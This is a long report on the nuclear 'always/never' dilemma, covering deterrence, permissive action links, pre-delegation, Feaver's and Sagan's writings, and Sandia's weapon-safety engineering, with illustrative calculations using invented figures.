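# The nuclear "always/never" dilemma and its use in writing on AI policy

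## What the always/never dilemma says

The always/never dilemma is a problem in the control of nuclear weapons. A state wants its weapons always to work when a legitimate leader orders their use, even in the hour after an enemy attack, and never to go off by accident or be used without authority. These goals conflict because much of what makes a weapon quick to use on a valid order also makes it easier to use without one. The political scientists Peter Feaver and Scott Sagan brought the phrase into academic writing in books published in 1992 and 1993. Weapons engineers at Sandia National Laboratories treat always/never as a design requirement, and writers on cyber policy and artificial intelligence have since borrowed it.

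States deal with the dilemma through nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and equipment leaders use to order, direct and restrain nuclear forces. Specialists call it NC3 when they include communications. Arceneaux and Feaver write in *The Fulcrum of Fragility* that every nuclear state faces the dilemma and that the command system is its main institutional means of coping with it.

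### The two demands

The always side is the demand that weapons be available and work whenever legitimate authority orders their use. It applies only when such an order is given, so a president who declines to fire violates neither the always side nor the never side. Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* that the United States spends enormous sums on robust communications and trains every level of command so that the president would still have usable options after a devastating attack.

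The never side covers both accidental detonation, such as when a bomb falls off a loading cart, and unauthorized use by a thief, a rogue crew or an officer acting on a forged order. These call for different precautions. Feaver mentions sensors that guard against accidents like the dropped bomb by blocking detonation unless the weapon goes through the spin and change of altitude of a real delivery. Procedures for authenticating a launch order guard against forged orders.

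Neither demand concerns whether an order is wise. If a president with sole authority orders an attack because of a false warning, a system that promptly carries it out has met both demands. In *Pressing the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) raise a similar worry that, where one person holds the authority, officers might follow even a completely irrational order given during a crisis.

The idea is older than Feaver's book. In *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, Steinbruner (1986) described "negative control" (preventing any unauthorized use) and "positive control" (ensuring that authorization can reach the forces and that they will act on it) as competing objectives.

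### Why deterrence needs the always side

The always side needs more defence than the never side, because a weapon that is always ready seems at first to be simply more dangerous.

The argument for the "always" side rests on deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate. Such a threat works only if the weapons behind it would survive the attack. An adversary that believes a single strike could disable the arsenal expects little retaliation if it strikes first and fears being struck if it waits, so in a crisis it has a reason to attack early. The owner of the vulnerable arsenal can reason the same way and may want to fire while it still can, which Arceneaux and Feaver call a "use them or lose them" dilemma. A failure on the "always" side can therefore also lead to nuclear explosions.

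Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) made the classic case that a deterrent of this kind is hard to build. The journalist Richard Rovere had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere took delivery for granted. Even if the bombers were dispersed to ten points, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the lip of the bomb crater, he estimated that the chance of one surviving the attack directed at it was on the order of one in a million. He listed six hurdles for any retaliatory force: it must operate stably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy the target despite civil defence.

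The third hurdle concerns command, and for a long time it got less attention than the others. Bruce Blair complained in the Brookings Institution's *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that strategists had spent twenty-five years on the survival of weapons and had thought too little about the system that would coordinate a response. Steinbruner wrote that many individual weapons would probably survive a dedicated attack, but that between 1 and 5 percent of the American or Soviet arsenal would be enough to incapacitate the opponent's command system.

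The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, however, reports that the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s was that American NC3 would still have assured massive, though perhaps less coherent, retaliation after a Soviet first strike. Leaders who remember the 1991 Gulf War will also hesitate to risk their country on a disarming strike, because an attacker can miss many targets. According to Clary's *Survivability in the New Era of Counterforce*, UN inspectors identified twenty-one Iraqi nuclear-related facilities in the month after the fighting, but American targeters had found only eight of them by the time it stopped, despite months of intense surveillance.

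Wohlstetter had already warned against relying too heavily on this kind of reassurance. He argued that the attacker's uncertainty differs from the defender's, because the attacker can watch the defences and choose when to strike. Still, Clary's case suggests that "always" need not mean certainty. Feaver asks for "high assurance", and deterrence seems to require a chance of retaliation high enough that no adversary would risk an attack.

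### How a measure for one side can harm the other

The simplest example of the conflict is the permissive action link, or PAL, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon or its launching system. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines it as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. A thief therefore can't use a stolen weapon, but neither can the legitimate crew if an attack has cut its link to the people who hold the code.

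Feaver says a system "fails impotent" if a failure leaves the weapons unusable when the country needs them. He contrasts this with merely failing safe, where a fault causes no explosion. A jammed lock can be either kind of failure, depending on whether there is a valid order to use the weapon.

Unlocking a permissive action link (PAL) takes time even when the lock works as intended. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examined a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. The instruction lists the steps between the sending of an order and the release of a weapon, which include receiving, decoding and authenticating the message and operating the PAL. Crews have to finish within a time limit. PALs also delay unauthorized use rather than rule it out, because modern versions are difficult but not impossible to bypass (Narang,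 2019, *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*).

Pre-delegation works in the opposite direction, by giving subordinate commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. An enemy who destroys the capital then gains much less, because commanders elsewhere already have their instructions. Feaver and Geers point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017) that the arrangement exists for the moment when all contact with political leaders is lost, so the commander must already have everything needed to give a legitimate launch order. The commander could therefore make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone further down the chain, and only the commander's integrity prevents this.

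Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authority, which is legal or political, from ability, which is physical. Pre-delegation has to give a commander both, or it is useless in the emergency it was designed for. It therefore cannot coexist with a lock whose code stays in the capital. Once the commander has the code, the lock may still stop a thief, but it no longer restrains the commander.

The balance can shift within a single crisis. Narang argues that every state must at some point give someone the ability to use its weapons, and that the real choice is when. He thinks Pakistan probably keeps tight central control in peacetime and would loosen it early in a conflict with India, for fear that its forces might otherwise be unable to use their weapons when needed. He presents this as a hypothesis because states guard the details closely. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic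 Stability*, argues that such arrangements raise the risk of unintended nuclear escalation even when neither side crosses an established red line.

The severity of the trade-off is debatable. Arceneaux and Feaver say that it forces compromises on all nuclear states. But Lewis and Tertrais compared the nine nuclear-armed countries and found no evidence that adversaries regard states that require a collective decision as less credible than those that leave it to one person. If they are right, some restraints do very little to weaken the always side. Feaver's wording is consistent with this, since he says only that a measure for one side "can" compromise the other.

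### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a lock lets through 1% of unauthorized attempts and jams on 2% of valid orders. These figures are invented.

With three such locks in series, all three must open. If they fail independently, an unauthorized attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A valid order must also open all three, so it succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94.1%, and fails about 5.9% of the time.

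An engineer can recover the lost reliability by building two channels of three locks each, either of which can release the weapon. A valid order then fails only if both channels jam, which has a probability of 0.059 × 0.059, or about 0.35%. But the second channel also gives an intruder another way in, which roughly doubles the chance of an unauthorized release.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Unauthorized attempts that succeed | Valid orders that fail |
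|---|---|---|
| One lock | 1% | 2% |
| Three locks in series | 1 in a million | 5.9% |
| Two parallel channels of three locks | about 2 in a million | about 0.35% |

The last arrangement does better than the single lock on both counts, so a gain for one side is not always a loss for the other. It requires six locks instead of one, with the codes, inspections and training that go with them. It eases the trade-off but does not remove it, because adding another lock to each channel or adding another channel would again help one side and hurt the other. A fourth lock in each channel would cut unauthorized success to about two in a hundred million but raise failed orders to 0.6%. A third channel would cut failed orders to about 0.02% but raise unauthorized success to three in a million.

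These results also depend heavily on the assumption that the locks and channels fail independently. If one unauthorized attempt in a thousand comes from an insider who has stolen every code, the chance of success rises to about one in a thousand, some five hundred times the figure in the table, and adding locks whose codes are kept in the same safe would not reduce it. The always side has the same weakness. If the attack that prompts the order also cuts both channels one time in a hundred, the share of orders that fail rises from 0.35% to about 1.3%. This explains the Pentagon's interest in independent safety switches with different patterns, where a flaw in one leaves the other working.

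Real command systems are much harder to quantify than this. Hayes gives a hypothetical case in which a missile works 90% of the time and its crews receive and act on a valid order 85% of the time, for a combined figure of 76.5%. Strategic Command's instruction calls for measuring both rates but leaves the crews' rate out of its weapon reliability calculation. Hayes also recalls a 1987 warning from Ashton Carter, later the US secretary of defense, that links fail and return from minute to minute under attack, and that any single probability of connection rests on so many assumptions that it means very little. The table shows the direction of the trade-off but can't be used to estimate its size in any actual arsenal.

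### Five elements and three kinds of use

A writer who applies the dilemma to another technology may keep only part of it. Readers can use the checklist below to compare these versions. It is original to this report and does not come from Feaver or any other writer cited here.

1. The always side: the demand that weapons be available and work whenever legitimate authority orders it, even after an attack.
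2. The never side: the demand that there be no accidental detonation and no unauthorized use.
3. The trade-off: the claim that measures for one side can weaken the other.
4. The reason the always side matters, which in the nuclear case is deterrence.
5. Who has authority to strike the balance.

The fifth element is the authority to decide how much risk to accept on each side, which is distinct from the authority to launch. In the United States only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, but Feaver recounts that members of Congress helped decide the balance of risk by pressing for the adoption of PALs. Someone has to make this decision because, on Feaver's account, no single solution is optimal and the right balance changes with technology and the strategic situation. Feaver and Geers give authority still more weight, adding strict civilian control as a third demand and calling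 the result a "trilemma".

Writers also differ in how openly they borrow the dilemma. In a named use, the writer includes the phrase "always/never" without giving a source. In a credited use, the writer adds the source, as do Lewis and Tertrais, who attribute the phrase to Feaver. In a paraphrased use, the writer states both demands in other words, as Steinbruner did with positive and negative control.

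A source can use the phrase "always/never" without describing a dilemma. The Department of Defense notes that insiders speak of an "always/never rule", under which a weapon must function whenever it is meant to and must not explode at any other time. These two requirements need not conflict. A driver wants a car that starts every morning and never catches fire, and no one calls this a dilemma, because a better battery does not make a fire more likely. The rule leaves out the third element, that serving one requirement can make the other harder to meet. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the Department partly supplies this element by explaining that designers weigh safety features against a warhead's performance. A Department directive on nuclear weapon safety also partly supplies it, by requiring that decisions on safety, security or control take into account their effect on the other two.

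## Feaver and Sagan: the phrase in political science, 1992 to 1993

An engineer can treat always/never as a specification for a warhead, but Feaver applied it to people. In the early 1990s, he asked how civilian leaders, who never handle nuclear weapons, can control the officers and crews who do.

### Civilian control over the people who hold the weapons

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver traced American policy since 1945 on who has physical custody of nuclear weapons. He asked whether civilians, rather than military experts, should oversee the arsenal, and what would make civilian control effective.

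Even a president with sole legal authority to use nuclear weapons depends on officers to guard the bombs, load them and fly them to the target. The "always" requirement means these officers need working weapons within reach and enough freedom to act if an attack leaves the capital unable to give orders, while the "never" requirement means they must not act on their own. The dilemma would therefore remain even if every bomb and lock worked perfectly.

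An essay from CSIS, a Washington think tank, raises the question of why nuclear command is so controversial when the president alone can order the use of the weapons, an arrangement some might call maximum civilian control. Part of the answer is the difference between authority and ability that Lewis and Tertrais describe.

Feaver's book describes two ideal types of command system, which Arceneaux and Feaver restate in their chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). Under assertive control, political leaders centralize both physical control of nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. This favours the never side but slows the forces' response. Under delegative control, lower-level commanders hold the weapons and have some freedom to decide on their use. This makes the forces readier but leaves fewer barriers to an accident or an unauthorized launch.

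According to Arceneaux and Feaver, in the early years of Israel's programme the civilian-led Israel Atomic Energy Commission held the nuclear cores while the Israel Defense Forces operated the aircraft and missiles. No officer had a complete weapon to misuse, but someone had to assemble the parts before anyone could fire.

Britain's Royal Air Force kept both the cores and the casings of its bombs, which had no electronic locks. The chief of the air staff could send the bombers to attack, or to a holding area to await instructions, without civilian direction. British missile submarines, which took over the main deterrent role in 1969, work similarly. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", kept in a safe aboard each boat, telling the commander what to do if contact with the political leadership fails. No technical lock enforces the letter, so civilian control at that point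 depends on the crew's willingness to follow it.

Feaver also argued in the book that new military technologies and doctrines had broken down the older division between civilian and military expertise. A rule about where to store a warhead is both a routine matter for the air force and a decision about who could start a nuclear war. On his account, civilian leaders have to decide for themselves where the division lies, which is why they argued so much about custody policy.

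### What pushes a state toward one kind of control

Feaver had much less evidence about newer nuclear states. In *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, published in *International Security* in the winter of 1992–93, he acknowledged that reliable data were scarce, so he offered a deductive framework, a set of general factors to help analysts interpret each country's policies as details emerged.

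One of these factors is time-urgency, the degree to which a state believes its weapons must be ready for rapid use. It is high for a country with a small arsenal, little territory and a nuclear-armed enemy, because a single strike might destroy everything the country has. Such a country has good reason to delegate. Feaver also expected new nuclear states to differ from the superpowers in strategy and domestic politics, and thought they might learn from American and Soviet experience without repeating all of it.

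Money was another factor, because states have to pay for the extra locks and channels that can ease the dilemma. Feaver wrote that the superpowers had "virtually unlimited resources" for such things. A poorer state may have to choose between more weapons and safer ones. A shortage of money makes the trade-off harsher, but does not obviously favour either type of control.

Thirty years later Arceneaux and Feaver compared an expanded list of factors with what outsiders know about the nuclear states other than the United States and Russia. Four of their factors make delegation more likely: a vulnerable arsenal, a stronger conventional enemy nearby, a plan to use nuclear weapons first, and armed forces with political influence. Political influence matters because military organizations tend to want control over their own operations. Domestic instability makes delegation less likely, since a leader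 who fears a coup wants the weapons under close central control.

| Country | Kind of control | External threats | Nuclear doctrine | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Delegative | Do not explain why it outlasted the Soviet Union | Does not fit | Fits: the armed forces had a say from the start |
| France | Apparently delegative in the Cold War, disputed since | Explain its origin but not its survival | Fits | Does not fit: a coup attempt brought no comparable tightening |
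| China | Assertive | Do not fit | Fits | Fits: leaders keep the military out of nuclear decisions |
| Israel | Apparently assertive | Fit | Fits | Does not fit: the military has great influence in other security matters |

Doctrine fits these four cases best, failing only in Britain. That fit may be partly circular, since analysts, including Narang by his own admission, have often inferred a country's command system from its nuclear strategy. The evidence for France is also thin, as specialists still dispute whether French submarine crews can launch without a code from political leaders.

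The table also shows that factors in the original framework can conflict. China has faced serious threats to its arsenal, which should push it toward delegation, but it plans to use nuclear weapons only late in a conflict, which should push it toward central control. Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, objected that Feaver's and Sagan's theories do not settle which pressure prevails in such a case. He added that both men had built their theories almost entirely on American experience, and he interviewed political and military figures from India, Pakistan and South Africa to widen the evidence. Feaver's list therefore helps an analyst identify relevant factors, but it can't predict what a particular state will do when they conflict.

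### Sagan's version: asking for the impossible

Sagan uses the phrase in only a few lines near the end of *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his book on the safety of American nuclear forces. He credits Feaver with having used it, then lists what political authorities had demanded of the military during the Cold War. Commanders had to be able and willing to destroy an enormous variety of targets in the Soviet Union at a moment's notice, on any day of the year. Their forces had to be effective whether the United States struck first or had already suffered a catastrophic nuclear attack. The military also had to maintain this capability without ever having a serious weapon accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorized use. Sagan concludes that the military commands "have been asked to do the impossible."

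Feaver's own definition is milder. In a passage from the 1992–93 article that Arceneaux quotes, Feaver calls for "a high assurance" on the always side and "a similar assurance" on the never side. A government can achieve that, and officials can argue about how small the remaining chance of failure should be.

Sagan takes "always" and "never" literally, and hardly any organization could meet that standard over a long enough period. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a serious accident is one in a hundred each year and that the years are independent. The chance of avoiding one for forty-five years is then 0.99^45, or about 64%. If better procedures cut the annual risk to one in a thousand, the chance rises to about 96%, which is a very large improvement but still short of "never".

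Sagan writes that the problems in his book reflect "the inherent limits of organizational safety," not incompetent organizations. He therefore doesn't conclude from a bad accident that leaders chose the wrong balance or that someone did the job badly, as the accident would suggest if the dilemma were mainly a choice of balance. Shifting the balance toward never might make accidents rarer, but people and procedures would still sometimes fail. He judges that the military did worse during the Cold War than the public knew at the time, but better than anyone should reasonably have expected.

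Part of the impossibility, however, came from how much the United States demanded of its nuclear forces. Deterrence requires the ability to retaliate, but it is much less clear that it requires the ability to strike first, or to hit so many kinds of target at a moment's notice. According to Narang, China demands less of its forces, since their retaliation has to be plausibly certain but need not be immediate. China could therefore store its warheads apart from its missiles for most of its nuclear history. Chinese units can't guarantee "never" in Sagan's literal sense either, but they have had fewer assembled weapons to safeguard.

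Sagan also defines the "never" side more broadly than Feaver does, including serious accidents that fall short of a nuclear explosion, such as a crash that damages a bomb without setting it off. Both differences make the task harder, and in both cases political authorities set it. His passage is strong evidence that the American military could not have fully met its instructions, but weaker evidence that no nuclear state could write itself more manageable ones.

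### Who coined the phrase?

Later writers usually credit Feaver with the phrase. Lewis and Tertrais write in War on the Rocks that he "famously termed" the tension this way, and Narang refers to what Feaver "called the always/never problem". Sagan, writing only about a year after Feaver's book came out, says more carefully that Feaver "has used the phrase", which leaves open whether someone else used it earlier.

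Feaver has not claimed to have coined the phrase in the places where one might expect him to. Speaking before the Senate, Feaver (2017) referred to "what might be called the always/never dilemma". In 2022 Arceneaux and Feaver wrote that states face a problem "known as" the always/never dilemma, citing the opening pages of *Guarding the Guardians* and no earlier source. That citation suggests that Feaver coined the phrase, but they may have cited his book simply because it has the fullest discussion.

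His earlier work does not settle the question. Stein and Feaver (1987), in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, studied the history of permissive action links. According to the publisher's description, the central problem is ensuring that weapons are used only on authorized orders, and not in an accident or by terrorists, allies or battlefield commanders acting on their own. The description covers only the "never" side of the dilemma and does not use the phrase. But it is poor evidence of the wording in a 124-page book, so Feaver may have used the phrase there, five years before the usual date.

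The terms most closely associated with Feaver's argument may have an older history too. Narang cites *Managing Nuclear Operations*, a 1987 collection edited by Ashton Carter, John Steinbruner and Charles Zraket, for two pairs of terms: positive and negative control, and assertive and delegative control. Arceneaux and Feaver cite *Guarding the Guardians* for the second pair.

The phrase may instead have come from weapons engineers. Sandia National Laboratories speaks of its commitment to the "Always/Never paradigm" and used the phrase as the title of a documentary about decades of safety work. But the laboratory finished the film only in 2010, according to History News Network's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (2014), so the title can't show what engineers called the problem in 1960. None of the laboratory texts considered here uses the phrase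 before 1992, but engineers may have said it to one another, or written it in classified papers, long before a political scientist put it in print.

Whoever coined the phrase, Wohlstetter described the problem before Feaver did. Narang and Sagan's introduction to *The Fragile Balance of Terror* quotes a passage from the version of *The Delicate Balance of Terror* published in 1959, in which Wohlstetter warned of an "accident problem". Putting forces on higher alert, dispersing them and making them mobile would reduce the risk of a deliberate attack, he wrote, but would also increase the risk of an irrational or unintended act of war. He thought the increase would be smaller than the reduction but still significant.

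Wohlstetter's passage describes the trade-off, gives deterrence as the reason for accepting it, and roughly compares the two risks. He wrote less there about officers who might act without permission, the part of the problem that most interested Feaver. Steinbruner had come closer to that part by 1986 with his distinction between positive and negative control. Among the works discussed here, the earliest printed uses of "always/never" are Feaver's, from 1992, and he did the most to establish the phrase in academic writing. It is unclear whether he invented it or picked it up from someone in the nuclear field.

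### A balance that moves during a crisis

Feaver's two types encourage analysts to give each country a single label. Narang had done this himself, but in 2019 he argued that it hides what matters most. In his view, assertive and delegative control are points on a scale, and a country can move along it as a crisis develops. Since every state must delegate at some point, he proposed classifying states by when they do.

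Some states delegate in peacetime. The United States during the Cold War and the British submarine force had enough confidence in their crews and procedures to accept the risk. A state might also delegate in peacetime because it fears that it will lose contact with its forces almost at once. Narang suspects that Pakistan may have done so briefly, after it tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and then fought India in the Kargil War without a dedicated command network. He thinks North Korea, like today's Pakistan, would probably delegate early in a crisis.

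A third group would wait until the middle of a war to delegate. These states have what Narang calls a catalytic strategy, in which they reveal or test a weapon to bring a powerful friend to their aid. He cites South Africa's plans in the 1980s, and Israel in 1973, when Defense Minister Moshe Dayan reportedly ordered an operational check of the country's nuclear forces so that the United States would notice. Such states might need to delegate very little, perhaps to a single bomber crew. China would delegate last, probably handing over the ability to launch only together with the order to launch.

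In Arceneaux's summary of the older framework, a delegative system gives commanders both the authority and the ability to use nuclear weapons. Narang counts ability alone. In his sense, it is almost a truism that all states delegate, because a head of government does not personally launch the missiles. The claim matters because of when states delegate. If a Chinese unit gains the ability to fire when it receives a valid order, the "never" safeguard is barely weakened beforehand. If a Pakistani unit gains it when Indian troops mobilize, the unit may spend days able to fire without having been ordered to.

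Narang writes that once Pakistan has sent out its battlefield missiles and lost contact with them, it may have ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier with a missile battery would have to judge whether the Indian advance threatened the country's existence. That danger might also help deter India from crossing the border. On this reasoning, a weaker never side accompanies a stronger always side and is also part of the threat that deters India.

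A single fixed balance between "always" and "never" can't describe a country that shifts from one side to the other like this. Whoever sets the balance must also decide in advance what event will shift it, and an adversary can cause that event. For example, India's decision to mobilize could in effect change Pakistan's command system.

Arceneaux and Feaver call systems that stay centralized in peacetime and delegate early in a crisis "conditional control." The shift to delegation creates risks that a peacetime inspection of the arsenal would not reveal. Preparing the weapons may look to the other side like preparation for an attack, and military officers gain influence over nuclear decisions as political oversight weakens. Both happen when leaders are most likely to misread events.

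Feaver has largely accepted the objection. In their 2022 chapter, he and Arceneaux say that the old framework treated command systems as static and that the useful question is when delegation occurs. They keep "assertive" as the name for late delegation and "delegative" for peacetime delegation. Narang keeps the always/never problem and concedes that people who use the older labels may have always understood them as the ends of a scale. Both sides still think the dilemma is real; they disagreed over how to describe a state's answer to it. Narang's placements of states remain tentative because few have ever had to move far from their peacetime posture.

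He also notes that the balance can differ between parts of one arsenal at the same time. India might keep its land-based missiles under central control until the end of a war, while a submarine crew can fire from the moment it leaves port. The never side still applies after a leader has given a first valid order. An article on limited nuclear strikes in War on the Rocks notes that American safeguards concentrate on preventing unauthorized use before the president has authorized any strike. The article argues that the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike, just when leaders most need to keep the war from spreading.

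## Sandia's engineers: the phrase as a design requirement

Sandia National Laboratories designs most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, including the switches and circuits that arm and fire them. Its engineers needed numerical requirements that a design could meet or fail. Sagan thought no organization could literally achieve "always" and "never", but an engineer can ask how rare each kind of failure has to be.

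*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) gives an insider's account of how they set those figures. Bill Stevens ran the department that Sandia created in 1968 to make weapon designs safer. By his account, the "always" requirement was given a number before the "never" requirement. In the 1940s the United States had enough fissile material for only a few bombs, so each one had to work. Designers wanted bombs to fall short of full yield less than once in 50,000 uses. They met that goal by duplicating parts, because some components came from ordinary products such as household oven timers. As the supply of fissile material grew in the early 1950s, a joint civilian and military committee relaxed the goal to one failure in 100.

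The "never" requirement didn't need a numerical standard at first, because crews kept the fissile core in a separate capsule and put it into the bomb only when preparing to use it. For one early bomb, inserting the capsule in flight took about half an hour. Stevens calls the separation an absolute safeguard against everything except deliberate human action.

In the mid-1950s, designers began to seal the fissile material inside the high explosive at the factory. According to Donnell's *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011), this "sealed-pit" weapon needed less maintenance and suited forces that had to respond quickly. But crews now stored complete weapons and carried them on bombers, and the weapons' safety in a fire or crash depended on probability.

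### The 1968 limits

A typical requirement of the 1960s limited the chance of a premature nuclear detonation from component failure to one in a million during storage, transport and handling. Carl Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which connected the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for weapon design. He saw that the figure had no unit and could mean one in a million per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile.

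Stevens sets out the problem but credits Walske with the most worrying interpretation. If the one-in-a-million figure applied to each weapon and the country had about 10,000 of them, the national risk would be about one in 100, which no one in authority could have defended. Sandia's designers had meant one in a million per accident.

Walske consulted several Sandia engineers and issued new standards on 14 March 1968. The table sets them beside the older reliability goals.

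| Event | Limit or goal |
|---|---|
| Weapon fails to give full yield in use (1940s goal) | 1 in 50,000 uses |
| Weapon fails in use (early 1950s goal) | 1 in 100 uses |
| Premature nuclear detonation before launch, normal conditions (1968) | 1 in a billion per warhead lifetime |
| Premature nuclear detonation before launch, accident conditions (1968) | 1 in a million per warhead exposure or accident |
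| Premature nuclear detonation after launch, before the final arming signal (1968) | 1 in 10,000 |

Under the new limit for normal conditions, 10,000 weapons carry a combined risk of about one in 100,000 over their lifetimes. The combined risk under the accident limit depends on how many weapons are in accidents. If a hundred were, it could reach one in 10,000, ten times the figure for normal conditions. Designers can make each weapon safer, but the number of accidents depends largely on how the military stores, moves and flies the weapons. In the 1960s the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air on alert, which exposed more weapons to crashes.

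The limits cover only part of the never side. They apply only if the warhead receives no signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring, so they exclude the case where someone sends the real arming signals without permission. Stevens treats that danger separately, as "use control", and argues that nobody can put a meaningful probability on it because it depends on what an adversary tries to do.

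The definition of an accident also removes much of the conflict between the two demands. "Abnormal environments" are those in which the military does not expect a weapon to remain fully reliable. A warhead in a burning aircraft has to be safe, but it doesn't have to work afterwards. Designers can therefore give up "always" in a fire, and the two demands conflict most in ordinary conditions, where a weapon must be both safe and ready.

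The "always" goal of one dud in 100 uses is far looser than the "never" limit of one premature detonation in a billion warhead lifetimes, although the units differ. The gap makes sense because nothing can reverse an accidental nuclear explosion, whereas a second weapon can make up for a dud as long as it doesn't have the same fault.

### Incompatibility, isolation and inoperability

Walske said in his letter that he expected the standards to add nothing to the time or cost of developing weapons, which suggests that he did not expect the numbers alone to change designs much. Stevens soon came to distrust the calculations behind such numbers. Contractors were claiming extraordinarily small probabilities of failure in their analyses, without the accident data to support them.

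The accident record was reassuring but limited. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser reports that 23 weapons had been directly exposed to fire in accidents without a nuclear detonation. If, for illustration, each exposure had an independent one-in-twenty chance of causing a nuclear detonation, there would still be about a 31% chance of none in 23 exposures. The record was therefore compatible with a risk many thousands of times higher than the 1968 limit.

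Designers had assumed that heat would open soldered joints and that a short circuit to ground would turn a weapon into a dud. But Donnell writes that some short circuits could lead to further faults and more dangerous situations. Sandia's laboratory tests found that the plastics around circuit boards charred and began to conduct electricity, so current could take paths that were not on any circuit diagram. After one such test, Sandia's managers urged a halt to production of a newly developed warhead, the W72, and the recall of the five or so already built. Engineers then added fuses to the design.

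Stevens wanted an approach that did not depend on predicting the course of every fire. By mid-1969 his department had outlined one, which Sandia later called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. It rests on three principles.

Isolation keeps electrical energy away from the parts needed for a nuclear explosion. Designers put those parts inside an "exclusion region" surrounded by barriers. The weapon must also be able to work, so a switch called the strong link can let energy through the barriers. The switch is built to keep blocking energy in conditions that would ruin ordinary components.

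Incompatibility ensures that the strong link responds to a real command but not to stray electricity. Many earlier safety switches responded to a 28-volt direct current, which a damaged aircraft might supply by accident. Sensors that detect a fall could not solve the problem either. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, two bombs fell and one's parachute opened, much as it would have in a real attack. The physicist Sidney Drell later judged that a single switch had prevented a full nuclear explosion. The new strong links responded only to a "unique signal", a pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to reproduce.

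No barrier can survive every accident, so designers also rely on inoperability. They include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails permanently before the barriers do. They can, for example, rely on a material's known melting point.

In a fire that keeps getting hotter, the system should behave as follows:

1. At first the strong link and the other barriers keep stray electricity out of the exclusion region.
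2. As the temperature rises, the weak link fails, and the weapon can no longer produce a nuclear explosion.
3. If the fire later destroys the barriers, electricity may get in, but the weapon is already dead.

The designer has to guarantee the order in which the parts fail, which is much easier than predicting the fire. When the crew receives a valid order to use the weapon, it sends the unique signal, and the strong link lets energy through while the weak link is still intact. Donnell says that designers must build safety around the need for the weapon to detonate with "exceptionally high reliability" when properly authorized. The weak link makes this hard because it is deliberately vulnerable, yet the weapon depends on it. If ordinary vibration or heat broke it, the weapon would be a dud.

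The unique signal shows that a person intended to arm the weapon, but not that the person had authority to do so. A permissive action link (PAL) or some other control has to stop a crew member who acts without orders.

### Safety devices that left weapons unusable

The W-47, a warhead for the Navy's Polaris submarine missiles, shows how badly a measure meant to ensure "never" can undermine "always." It used mechanical safing, a physical obstruction inside the nuclear part of the weapon. Stevens describes an earlier bomb that worked on this principle, with inert material inside its hollow core that the crew could remove only after takeoff. If the obstruction does not come out, the weapon cannot explode as intended, even on a valid order.

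In the mid-1960s the safety mechanism on the W-47 was so troublesome that, in Schlosser's account, there was almost no confidence that the warhead would work. The Livermore laboratory, which had designed it, tried for four years to fix the mechanism and failed, and the Navy had to replace all the warheads.

A fault of this kind is much worse than a dud rate of one in 100, because independent duds are spread thinly across an arsenal, while every W-47 had the same mechanism. Submarines were the part of the force most likely to survive a surprise attack, so retaliation might have depended on the weapons with this fault. It is less certain that the fault weakened deterrence, since a Soviet leader who did not know about it would still have been deterred. It would have mattered most after deterrence had failed.

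Schlosser writes that the batteries in early PALs tended to run down without warning, and that crews then could not unlock the weapons. In Feaver's terms, those weapons had failed impotent. The W-47's mechanism guarded against accidents and the PAL against unauthorized use, so safeguards for either part of "never" can prevent a weapon from working.

A reliability check can also make a weapon less safe. Around the early 1970s, according to Stevens, technicians ran a special test on weapons for bad contacts in their electrical connectors, a reliability problem. An operator attached some of the cables in the wrong order and sent voltage into the arming circuits of a real weapon, partially arming it.

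### The military's resistance to retrofits

Officers who had seen safety devices fail had some reason to distrust new ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expressed the third element of the dilemma when they opposed locks on nuclear weapons, arguing, in a line Schlosser quotes, that "No single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness."

The opposition could become personal. Stevens remembers the military's hostility to Walske over PALs. He also recalls that Marv Gustavson, a Livermore scientist, did not get clearance for an official tour of NATO nuclear sites, and that the openly stated reason was his persistent advocacy of advanced use control.

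The argument over retrofits began in earnest in 1974, when Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler formally questioned the safety of older bombs on aircraft kept ready for immediate takeoff. Fowler and Robert Peurifoy, Sandia's director of weapon development, wanted the military to retire these weapons or fit them with the new safety devices. Their colleagues gave "burned board" briefings, passing around charred circuit boards to show what fire could do. Military officials replied that there was already "enough safety", and some people resented the laboratories for exposing flaws in their own work, according to William Burr's commentary for the National Security Archive.

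New weapons began to receive the devices in the second half of the 1970s, but retrofitting older ones was slow. Schlosser cites an official estimate of $360 million to retrofit the two most widely used Air Force bombs. In 1979 the Pentagon agreed to schedule some retrofits if they did not interfere with buying new weapons. Work on the Mark 28 bomb started in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out. Some weapons that did not meet the 1968 limits remained on alert aircraft until 1990.

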